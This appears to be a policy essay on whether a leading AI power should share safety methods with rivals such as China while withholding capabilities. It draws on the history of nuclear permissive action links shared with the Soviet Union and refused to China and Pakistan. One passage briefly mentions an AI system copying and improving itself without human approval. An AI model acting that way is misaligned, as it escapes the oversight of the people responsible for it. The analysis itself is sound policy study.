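# Sharing AI Safety Methods with Rival Powers While Withholding Capabilities

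## The proposal to share safety and withhold capability

A proposal in technology policy and arms control would have the country that leads in artificial intelligence give its rivals the methods that keep AI systems from causing harm, but withhold whatever makes those systems more powerful. In most versions, the United States is the leader and China is the recipient, while Russia appears in older, military versions. The usual precedent comes from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that stop anyone without authorisation from arming or firing a nuclear weapon. American officials wanted Soviet weapons secured in this way, but did not want to strengthen the Soviet arsenal.

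American companies lead Chinese ones in late 2026, but estimates of the gap depend on who measures it and how. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a lag that may reach nine months, whereas *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China also has more companies near the front. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American champions and dozens of Chinese contenders.

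### What would pass and what would stay

A safety method is any technique, tool or procedure meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. Candidates for sharing include alignment, evaluation and security methods. Alignment methods change a model's behaviour, for instance by training it towards answers that people rate highly. Evaluation methods test models, for example to find out whether they can help someone design a pathogen or break into a computer network. Security methods keep outsiders from stealing a model or tampering with it, and some would also let one government check another's claims about its AI systems.

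Capability is what an AI system can do, together with the knowledge needed to make it do more. The leader would therefore withhold its model weights, the numbers set during training that are enough to run a copy of the model. It would also withhold its training methods, its most advanced chips and its frontier models (the most capable models of the day).

The United States already withholds capability from China, and the proposal would also have it share safety methods. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Ahmed lists these export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, along with a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, a cheap way to copy some of its abilities).

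Some of the safety methods that the proposal would share have already reached China through academic journals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Rivals can read published work whether or not anyone in government approves. The open question is whether to share methods that companies and governments have not published, and the practical know-how that papers leave out.

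How the leader shares matters too. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which the parties acknowledge common views or pursue common goals independently, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The PAL precedent fits neither label very well, because one side told the other about something it already had. Bucknall and colleagues call this unilateral sharing, and they think a leader may choose it when sharing serves its own interests and the technology allows it. One-way sharing needs much less contact than a joint laboratory, so it gives each side fewer chances to learn things it was not meant to learn.

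### How the idea entered American policy

According to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Jason Matheny drew the nuclear comparison when he called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI" in a May 2020 interview with the podcast Eye on AI (2020). Matheny was then the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise it and the president. He was proposing a lock for rivals, but most of his work for the Commission at that point concerned allies, including a plan for a multilateral working group on AI collaboration.

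The proposal appeared in the Commission's final report in 2021. NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* ends with five recommendations, the last of which is that the Departments of Defense and Energy fund research on technical means of preventing the spread of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons. This would include work on features such as standard ways to stop unauthorised users from operating a weapon or reprogramming it by changing its key parameters. The chapter adds that "if appropriate, these methods could be shared with Russia and China", or potentially with other countries, to prevent the weapons from spreading or escaping control.

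In an endnote, the Commission qualifies even that. It cites the American sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union as its model but doubts that AI has an equivalent. An equivalent technology would have to lower the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation by an AI system without significantly raising that system's military performance. If such technologies appeared, the government would have to consider cooperation case by case. (The note dates the Soviet episode to the 1970s, while Bucknall and colleagues date it to the early 1960s.) The web summary that NSCAI published alongside the full chapter repeats the research recommendation but omits the sentence about Russia and China, so the idea does not appear there.

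Elsewhere in the chapter, the Commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify compliance and partly because it expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be empty. It also judged that both countries were likely to field systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. The Commission does not spell out its reasons, but these judgments suggest why a lock would appeal to it. Unlike a treaty, a lock does not depend on the rival keeping its word. It helps as long as the rival wants control over its own weapons, which it presumably does.

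By January 2025 the comparison had moved from weapons to AI in general. The U.S. government's new AI Safety Institute wanted good safety practice "globally adopted to the greatest extent possible". *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from RAND, which Matheny by then led, cited the PAL case as a reason to think that the United States might again want, in its own interest, to keep a competitor safer. It advised starting with non-technical subjects, for fear of what technical help might reveal.

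### Why a leader might want a safer rival

The argument for sharing is that a failure in one country's AI can hurt people in another, so it holds even without goodwill between the countries. RAND gives three examples: the spread of dangerous biotechnology, a crisis that begins when an autonomous military system fails, and a large accident in AI systems that important parts of the world economy depend on.

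NSCAI worked out the military example most fully. A weapon may not perform as intended, two automated systems may interact on a battlefield in untested ways, or a machine or an officer may misread a signal. AI also speeds up fighting, which leaves commanders less time to stop an escalation that neither government wanted. In each case the danger to the United States comes from a rival's bad engineering, which a stronger American arsenal does not fix.

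The same logic applies to theft and misuse. If a criminal group copies the weights of a Chinese model from a poorly guarded server, it can use the model against victims in any country. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, so misusing those models requires no theft. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. A developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, so users everywhere get whatever protections and gaps the model had at release.

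Rivals sometimes act together on shared dangers of this kind. Bucknall and colleagues point to agreements between the United States and China against money laundering through cryptocurrency. They suggest that rivals could similarly share techniques that reliably reduce the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval, provided the techniques lower global risk overall and reveal no sensitive commercial or security information.

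In discussing who may authorise a nuclear launch, NSCAI described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does something risky because it fears that the other will. A country that is confident its rivals are not building reckless command systems has less reason to build one itself. Shared safety methods might also provide this kind of reassurance, but only if each side can see that the other really uses them.

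### Why a leader might hesitate

A lock on a warhead does not increase its range or explosive power, but many AI safety methods are harder to separate from capabilities.

A method is dual-use if people can use it both for safety and to make systems more powerful or more harmful. For example, a teacher can set an old exam paper to find out what a pupil doesn't know, but the pupil can also study from it. RAND describes the same problem with AI evaluations. A test that measures how well a model can assist offensive cyber operations could also be used to train a model to assist them.

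A capability externality is a gain in capability that is a side effect of a safety method. Headlights, for example, prevent collisions after dark, but they also let a car make night journeys it could not make before. The standard AI example, which Bucknall and colleagues use, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model towards those with higher ratings. RLHF both makes a model safer and improves its performance.

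A recipient has to choose to turn a dual-use method to another purpose, so a promise about how it will use the method at least addresses the worry, even if the leader doubts the promise. No promise can remove a capability externality, because it arises even when the recipient does exactly what it said it would do. RLHF raises both worries. As RAND observes, developers can use it to train a model towards the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party as easily as towards freedom and equality.

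Knowledge can also leak more slowly, through interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model when it computes an answer. Researchers pursue it largely to check that advanced systems are safe. But RAND reports that in a few cases its discoveries have inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that made the systems more efficient without making them safer. Efficiency gains are most useful to developers who are short of chips, and American export controls are meant to limit Chinese developers' supply. Careless sharing could therefore give a rival some of the capability the leader was trying to withhold.

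Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the risk that joint safety research advances the most capable AI anywhere from the risk that it helps the rival catch up. A method that improved American and Chinese models equally would preserve the American lead but still bring dangerous abilities closer, which could be a reason not to do the research even alone. They also describe two risks that have little to do with capability. A partner might learn secrets used in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, or might hide a backdoor in shared infrastructure it helps to build.

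One objection to withholding capabilities is that China's researchers are good and will sooner or later discover most of what is withheld themselves. RAND accepts much of this point but replies that even a lead of months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Measured by performance, the gap had shrunk to 6 percent by June 2026, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

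Either side of the argument can use these numbers. A small lead is easy to lose, so a leak that saved the recipient two months would do serious harm. But a recipient that close behind would probably have reached the same insight soon anyway, in which case the leak does less harm than it seems to. The same reasoning also reduces the benefit of sharing, because a safety method that China would have discovered by next summer improves safety only in the months before then. That may still be worthwhile if a dangerous system first goes into use during those months.

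### Three questions for every case

Whether to share is thus a question about particular methods and particular recipients, as NSCAI saw when it asked for case-by-case review. For any case, past or proposed, there are three things to find out:

1. Did the recipient become safer, or would it?
2. Did capability leak, or would it?
3. Would the recipient accept the help and use it?

It is hard to show that sharing a safeguard has improved safety. A recipient that later has a similar device might have built it without help. A safeguard can also change how the recipient behaves. RAND recounts that American officials declined to share PALs with Pakistan partly because they feared that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so raise the total risk. Sharing should therefore be judged by the danger that remains after the recipient has adjusted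 to the new protection.

Bucknall and colleagues attribute the transfer of early PALs partly to the fact that they were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about weapons. An AI method would meet the same high standard if someone could describe it usefully without also describing how to build a stronger model. Any gain to the recipient must then be compared with the leader's own gain, since the leader may care more about its lead than about the absolute level of capability.

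Acceptance gets the least attention of the three, perhaps because people in the leading country tend to assume that anyone would want the help, an assumption the record does little to support. NSCAI noted in 2021 that China had resisted American attempts to set up a strategic security dialogue for nearly a decade, although Chinese experts had recently participated actively in unofficial talks on military AI. RAND blames a lack of earlier contact between experts for the failure to cooperate with China and Pakistan on PALs, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. Software from a rival may also contain a backdoor, so a government would be foolish to install any it cannot inspect.

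Limiting what the leader reveals can make its help harder for the recipient to accept. The leader can protect its secrets by sharing only a product the recipient can't inspect or a bare outline of the method, but the recipient has reason to distrust the product and may be unable to use the outline. A full explanation would solve both problems, but it is also the form of help most likely to transfer capabilities.

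## The Soviet Union, 1961–1963: telling a rival about nuclear locks

Between 1961 and 1963, American officials told the Soviet Union that a nuclear weapon could carry a coded lock, called a permissive action link, and that the United States was fitting these locks to its own weapons. They handed over no device or design, so this was about as little help as a country with a technical lead can give a rival. The United States gave up little by sharing the idea, partly because the lock was still crude and had been built for a problem that the Soviet Union mostly did not have.

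### A lock for weapons on allied soil

The lock began as a way of controlling allies. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with several NATO countries in Europe, although American law required it to keep possession of them. In a closed session of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled that members touring the bases in late 1960 had found only "a token custody". Aircraft in Germany and Turkey stood ready on the runway with live bombs aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, guarded by one young American with a carbine. As the story goes, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the plane tried to leave without orders, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

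Agnew proposed an electronic lock with the master control in American hands. Holifield wanted it as insurance against sabotage, seizure or what he called a "Colonel's Revolt".

In May 1962, Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, listed what such a lock might achieve, from easiest to hardest. It might stop a single deranged person, or satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control. It might also keep American and allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought existing precautions already dealt at least partly with the deranged individual. He thought no available lock could fully defeat a seizure, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had yet developed a way to make it do so.

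Kennedy went ahead with the locks that were available. His order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), committed the government to buying them for every nuclear weapon dispersed to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. This was the widest of the five programmes Wiesner had costed. It was expected to cost about $23 million, with installation finished in August 1964. The narrowest would have covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on quick alert, for about $3 million.

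The armed forces were wary. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Holifield's committee that a hurried device could in effect disarm American troops. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications, troops in the field would be left with weapons that did not work. The worry was practical, since the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander. Wiesner answered that commanders could keep the code at any level they liked, even with the American custodian beside the weapon. Giving the custodian the code would make the weapon as ready as it had been without the lock, but it would also give up most of the control the lock added.

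The services eventually came to support the locks because the locks offered a military advantage. In a time of tension, the services could scatter locked weapons widely, which made them harder to destroy or capture, and still decide who could use them.

### How the lock worked

In a typical bomb of the period, a battery charged a bank of capacitors, which then released a burst of high-voltage current into the detonators. A PAL was a coded switch that interrupted this chain. In a January 1961 memo, Agnew described a small receiver buried in the weapon, with a cable running to a socket that the crew could reach. The switch held the arming circuits open, so the weapon could not charge until someone sent the right code through the socket to close it. The crew then armed the weapon in the usual way.

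The first programme used a simpler lock for the shells, the shorter-range missiles and some bombs. It was a mechanical combination lock that covered the socket for the arming plug. The crew kept the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

Later models had longer codes and more functions. Public lists run from A to F and have no category E.

| Category | Code | What it did |
|---|---|---|
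| A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
| B | 4 digits | Similar switch for bombs, with fewer wires, so a pilot could operate it from the cockpit; crews could check the code, relock the weapon or change the code |
| C | 6 digits | Locked the user out after too many wrong codes; possibly just a late version of B |
| D | 6 digits | Accepted several codes, so that one message could unlock a chosen group of weapons; other codes served for training or disabled the weapon |
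| F | 12 digits | Similar to D, with a longer code |

The early switches protected a weapon mainly by being hard to reach. Dan Caldwell (1987), in *Permissive Action Links*, writes that designers soon saw how easily someone could "wire around" them. The designers then buried the switch deeper and wrapped it, or the whole weapon, in a skin that wrecked the weapon if anyone pierced it. Researchers at the Livermore laboratory began work on this kind of protection in 1961 and had shown by 1964 that it would work, so this hard part of the technology was still experimental during the years of the disclosures. By 1987, when Peter Stein and Peter Feaver published *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, experts believed that even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off the newest weapons without the code.

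A PAL is not designed to prevent accidents. Other parts do that, such as sensors that keep a missile warhead from arming until they detect the acceleration and free fall of a real flight. A PAL also can't stop a government that has the code from acting on bad information. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported several American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. If he and his superiors had believed it and ordered a launch, a lock would have opened as it would for any valid order.

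### Passing on the idea

The first disclosure was a 1961 magazine article that the Pentagon helped to publish. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed the locks in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. Readers in Moscow could dismiss a magazine article as gossip more easily than a public speech by a named official.

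American officials then briefed a group of academics, who raised the subject at the 1963 Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings where scientists from the two blocs discussed nuclear weapons outside official channels. It came up again at a meeting in Chicago the same year. Soviet scientists could ask questions at such meetings, which they could not do by reading McNaughton's speech, and neither government had to admit that it was negotiating.

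A Soviet listener could learn from all this that a coded switch in the arming circuit was feasible and that the Americans thought it worth paying for. The listener would also have had some reason to worry less about a rogue officer on a NATO base, even if the Soviet Union copied nothing. The United States did not share its circuit drawings, its procedures for handling codes or its research on tamper-proofing.

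The government kept the details of the programme secret even while it publicised the principle. Kennedy's order and Wiesner's memo were both secret. In September 1962, after the magazine article and before McNaughton's speech, Holifield assured Lemnitzer that his committee had handled the matter "on a completely secret basis", with no publicity.

There is less evidence for these contacts than for the locks themselves. The White House papers released so far deal with NATO, and in them neither Kennedy nor Wiesner raises the question of telling Moscow. Historians reconstructed much of the sequence long afterward, from interviews and inference. Memories of a conversation at Pugwash can establish that an American brought up locks, but they are weak evidence of what the Soviet side did with the information.

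The date is also uncertain. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, describes in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) an American approach in 1971 in which the Soviets showed no interest. The NSCAI may date the disclosure to the 1970s because of this later approach. The two episodes are easily merged into one successful transfer, although by Reed's account the Soviets turned down the second offer.

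### The argument in Washington

Officials who favoured telling the Soviet Union about the locks feared a launch that Moscow had not ordered. American locks could not stop a Soviet officer from firing a missile on his own initiative, and the United States would suffer the consequences whatever Soviet leaders had intended.

The Cuban crisis made the fear much more vivid. It also exposed the same weakness on the American side, because the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have locks. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's permission.

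Other officials feared that once the Soviet leadership was sure of its own forces, it might put its whole missile force on alert during a crisis. A government that doubts its officers has a reason to keep its missiles below full readiness, even then. These officials also expected the American public to object to helping an enemy secure weapons aimed at American cities.

The alert objection was stronger than it may sound, judging by what is now known of Soviet practice. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig 2025) describes early Soviet missiles standing on duty without their warheads, which special custody units kept in storage. To raise the alert level, these units had to take the warheads out of storage, move them to the launchers and mount them. Each step weakened the physical separation that Moscow relied on for control. Soviet planners still counted on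 being able to do all this in a crisis, so a lock that made mounting the warheads safer would also have made it more tempting.

The restraint did not last, and American locks had no visible part in ending it. In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union deployed silo-based missiles that it could keep ready for long periods. The custody units mounted the warheads and handed the armed missiles to their crews, while launch orders still travelled over the ordinary military communications system. Better missiles had raised Soviet readiness before the command system caught up. This weakens the long-run case for withholding the lock, although it doesn't show that opponents of sharing were wrong about a crisis in, say, 1963.

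The objection also matches the American services' reason for accepting PALs, which was that the locks let them disperse weapons more freely. A Soviet general could have valued the locks for the same reason. A lock could therefore make its owner more willing to deploy weapons, which is a form of risk compensation.

The choice of channels probably helped with public opinion, because a speech about how America secured its own weapons gave critics much less to attack than a shipment of locks to Moscow would have.

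### Did the Soviet Union adopt the lock?

Soviet leaders needed locks less than American leaders did, because they controlled their weapons mainly by keeping them away from the people who would fire them. The earliest bombs were stored as components that only specialised crews could assemble. From 1958 a separate branch of the Defence Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, kept the finished weapons in its own depots and released them only on orders from above. Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard. The Soviet Union also had no equivalent of the American nuclear weapons loaded on foreign pilots' aircraft in Germany.

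The General Staff did distribute codes to units in advance, so that an officer who received an order to deploy weapons could check that it was genuine. But the codes only authenticated the order, and the weapons had no lock to stop an officer who ignored them. According to Podvig, blocking devices similar to PALs arrived "much later".

The Soviet navy was the exception to separate custody. From the late 1950s, warship and submarine crews took charge of nuclear torpedoes and missiles once they were loaded, so locks might have added the most protection at sea. But the American example gave little reason to fit them there, since the US Navy resisted PALs longer than the other services and relied on procedures that required most of a submarine's crew to take part in a launch.

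Soviet planners took up command and control in earnest only in the later 1960s, and they did so for domestic reasons. Rival missile designers were fighting over strategy in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A high-level commission settled it by recommending that the country ride out an attack and then retaliate. This strategy needed a network that could deliver a genuine order during a nuclear war and would not deliver a false one. The engineers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

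As far as outsiders can tell, they met that goal with a system quite unlike the American one. In peacetime the launch equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. The national leadership must first send a preliminary command, which opens the channels that carry launch orders. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, this arrangement rules out both accidental and unauthorised launch commands.

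Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that Soviet designers went further in the early 1980s, building a system that let the top leaders bypass the whole chain of command and fire missiles by remote control. While a PAL makes a weapon's crew wait for a code, this system could leave the crew out altogether. That protected against a mutinous colonel but, in Blair's view, left the country more exposed to irrational leaders.

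Some evidence suggests that the Soviets had devices closer to the American kind. Anatoli Gribkov, a former Soviet general, implies in *Operation ANADYR* (1994), written with the American general William Smith, that Soviet forces at some point had technical controls on their weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile but lacked operational control of it, because the weapons depended on electronic locks and a command system that Russia controlled. Reed, however, says the Soviets never had PALs and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". The accounts may conflict partly because they concern different decades and different weapons. Reed's description fits the early 1960s well, but it is hard to reconcile with the electronic locks on the weapons in Ukraine.

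Even if the Soviet Union eventually had locks, the American disclosure need not be the reason. Nearly all of Soviet command and control as it later existed came after 1963, so the order of events is little evidence that the disclosure led to the locks. A country that had built thermonuclear weapons could also have thought of a coded switch on its own. The lack of any known Soviet acknowledgement, however, is only weak evidence against American influence. Podvig notes that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are virtually nonexistent and that most of what is known about them comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. A remark at Pugwash could have prompted a study in Moscow without leaving any record.

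Most likely, the Americans drew attention to the idea of nuclear locks, and Soviet engineers developed their own version once their missiles made locks necessary. To show greater American influence, a historian would need a Soviet document or a designer's testimony that mentions the American example.

The United States was slow to fit its own locks, which is a reason not to expect quick results from hinting to a rival about them. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discovered that many tactical weapons still lacked PALs, and fitting them took another two years. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had simple mechanical locks. Blair claimed that until 1977 the Air Force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros, so that no crew would be without it. The Air Force has denied that anyone ever used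 such a code to enable one of the missiles. If Blair is right, the United States installed the locks on these missiles but chose not to use them, and a rival looking only at the hardware would not have known.

### Why the lock could be shared without the weapon

Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, remarked that a child could grasp the mechanics of the lock. It is a switch in the arming circuit that only a code can unlock. Engineers who knew this much could build locks for their own weapons from their own parts, so no American had to visit a Soviet laboratory to help. Jeffrey Ding has since made this simplicity the centre of a general theory of when rivals share safety technology.

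The lock also had little to do with how the warhead worked. Agnew's receiver was a box on a cable, and he could explain it by mentioning only the circuits it interrupted, without describing the shape of the nuclear core, the arrangement of the explosives or the other secrets of weapon design.

The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and could deliver thermonuclear weapons by 1961, so a hint about locks would not help it build one. It also had little to gain from learning how to defeat an American lock, since a state with a large arsenal has little use for a few captured weapons. A terrorist group or a country without nuclear weapons would have a great deal to gain, which may be why American officials kept guarding the technical details after they had shared the idea. In 1976 an admiral testifying to Congress about the locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), repeatedly declined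 to explain how they worked.

Later locks would have been harder to describe safely. The skin that protects against tampering has to enclose the weapon or its most sensitive parts, and anyone who understands how it works is closer to getting through it. Some accounts suggest that codes on newer models can also set the size of the explosion, which would make the lock part of how the weapon performs. McNaughton could talk about PALs in public in 1962 because they were still simple switches, and their designers had only begun to build them into the bomb.

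## After 1990: locks refused to China and Pakistan, safeguards shared with Russia

After 1990 the United States had to decide again whether to help other nuclear states keep control of their weapons. It refused PALs to China and Pakistan, though it helped both countries guard their nuclear material. It went much further with Russia, where American and Russian weapons engineers worked together on warhead safety for more than a decade. An accident or theft in any of the three countries could have hurt Americans, so the danger alone does not explain the difference.

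The locks had also become harder to share, because by 1990 an engineer could not explain one properly without explaining some of the weapon.

### China asks for locks

In 1982 Harold Agnew, who had proposed the original lock and later directed Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Chinese specialists asked him for help with PALs. He took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow it. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes the episode. Siegfried Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and lobbied for the exchanges that followed, so he knows the events at first hand but is hardly neutral about them.

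Over the next decade the two countries' weapons scientists got to know each other. In 1988 a Chinese group that included Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos. In 1990 John Hopkins, who led the laboratory's weapons programme, toured Lop Nur and the main weapons institute at Mianyang with four companions, including Danny Stillman, the laboratory's intelligence chief. China invited Stillman to its secret nuclear sites at least ten times between 1990 and 2001, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*.

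By May 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had written a white paper for Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy. They concluded that Chinese designers had focused on making warheads reliable and had left safety to the people handling them. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, so an accidental detonation of the high explosive at a single point could cause a significant nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack the insensitive explosives that American designers used to make such accidents less likely. Hecker's group added that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, though Hecker offers no further evidence of this.

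Clinton administration officials decided not to share the lock with China because they feared it would reveal too much about American weapons, according to a New York Times report that *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes at length. Explaining how a lock resists tampering also shows where to attack it, so sharing the lock might have helped China defeat American ones. This worry is fairly weak on its own, since China would first have had to obtain an American weapon. It is more serious if nobody can explain the lock without also describing the firing system around it.

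Hecker wanted the laboratories to work with China on warhead safety anyway, and his Chinese hosts told him in October 1994 that they wanted the same. The State Department had approved exchanges that July but limited them to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. A group from six agencies supervised the work. Many in Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

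The narrower programme held five large workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 it ran a week-long demonstration in Beijing of equipment for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. But civilian institutes did much of this work, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

The Chinese had reasons for distrust too. Three of the five Americans who toured the weapons sites in 1990 were associated with intelligence work, and the Chinese knew that only Hopkins and his wife were full weapons scientists. When Chinese visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return, the Department of Energy refused. China also kept secrets. During Hecker's week in Mianyang, his hosts' institute exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur, which he did not know at the time.

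### The Cox report and its aftermath

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese man had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information on the W-88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, and some on six other American warheads.

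The Cox committee linked this loss to the visits. According to the USC US-China Institute, it alleged that managers from China's weapons academy had travelled to American laboratories to collect intelligence. It also treated the exchanges of the early 1990s as a channel for nuclear secrets. But the institute also notes that the American government had never definitively assessed the risks and benefits of such exchanges.

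Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues at Stanford soon criticized the committee's work for errors of fact and conclusions that the evidence did not support. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah judged that China had obtained classified design information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to keep its scientific contacts, because they could help with safety and command and control. Hecker says that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

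The exchanges stopped all the same. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the laboratories.

When relations improved in 2003, Hecker tried to restart the exchanges. General Qian Shaojun, who led China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter from the Department of Energy stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The demand was partly personal, because many Chinese had believed the Cox committee, and even friends and relatives suspected the country's weapons pioneers of building their careers on stolen work. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration would sign such a letter, so the weapons laboratories never resumed the exchanges.

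Cooperation on civilian sites was more successful. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Official contact has since lapsed. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and two Chinese organisations held unofficial talks at the same centre (NTI, 2026).

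It is unclear how much the cooperation improved security at China's military sites. Hecker writes in one place that the Americans are not sure how much of the improved practice reached those sites, and in another that the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. Chinese designers worked on warhead safety without American help. They said they had demonstrated insensitive explosives in the test of July 1996, the last of a series that also produced smaller, lighter warheads. The tests made Chinese weapons both safer and better, which is roughly what American officials feared would happen if they helped with warhead safety.

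### Pakistan: equipment outside the weapon

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. According to the New York Times report that Lewis quotes, Washington debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, first after those tests and again after the attacks of September 2001. By the second debate, news had emerged that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden that summer.

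Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, offered Pakistan help with nuclear security in 2001. According to *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*, by Feroz Hassan Khan, the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the Pakistani arsenal, accepted training but declined technology that it thought intrusive or likely to expose the programme's secrets. Khan, a retired brigadier general, had directed arms control at the division.

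The United States still gave Pakistan substantial help. The Bush administration spent almost $100 million on it over six years, according to Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), while the Stimson Center puts the sum at more than $100 million between 2001 and 2007. The money paid for training in the United States, equipment for detecting nuclear material and a training centre in Pakistan. Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security* also mentions intrusion detectors and identity-checking systems.

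Fences, sensors and detectors work from outside the weapon, so Pakistan could use them without telling American engineers anything about its warheads. But Khan thought Pakistan was unlikely to accept foreign-made sensors at its sensitive sites. He suggested placing them at bridges and other places where smugglers would have to pass. If he is right, the American intrusion detectors may not have ended up where they would have been most useful.

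Nobody outside Pakistan could easily tell what the programme had achieved. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," a former official said in a report carried by the NZ Herald. The training centre was still far from operational in 2007. Secrecy also delayed outside scrutiny. The New York Times held the story back for three years, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence* (2007). Khan is more positive, crediting American training with improving Pakistani practice and describing new systems for vetting staff and accounting for nuclear material. He doesn't say how much of this Pakistan would have done on its own after 2001.

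### Why Pakistan got no locks

A modern PAL has to fit the weapon it locks, so American engineers would have needed details of a Pakistani warhead's design to adapt one. Khan points out that no country shares such secrets. Pakistan also had to consider what Washington might do with the knowledge. American newspapers and analysts were discussing plans to seize the arsenal if Pakistan's government fell, and Khan complains that such talk made useful help less likely.

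Pakistani officials also suspected that American parts might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. The New York Times reported this, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn repeated it. The fear was reasonable because some American locks already accepted a code that disabled the weapon, and adding a hidden command to do the same to a Pakistani warhead would have been a small change. To rule this out, Pakistani engineers would have had to understand every part of the lock, which American officials did not want.

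Khan adds that a lock can encourage the country that receives it to deploy and disperse its weapons, which makes them easier to use. In peacetime, Pakistan keeps its nuclear weapons apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. A lock adds the most security once a weapon is assembled and in the field, so locks might have made Pakistan feel safe enough to deploy weapons it would otherwise have left in storage.

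Lawyers also objected to sharing PALs, and State Department officials and others ruled that it would break both the NPT and American law. The treaty's first article forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or control over them. The treaty recognises only countries that tested before 1967 as nuclear powers, so Pakistan counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons.

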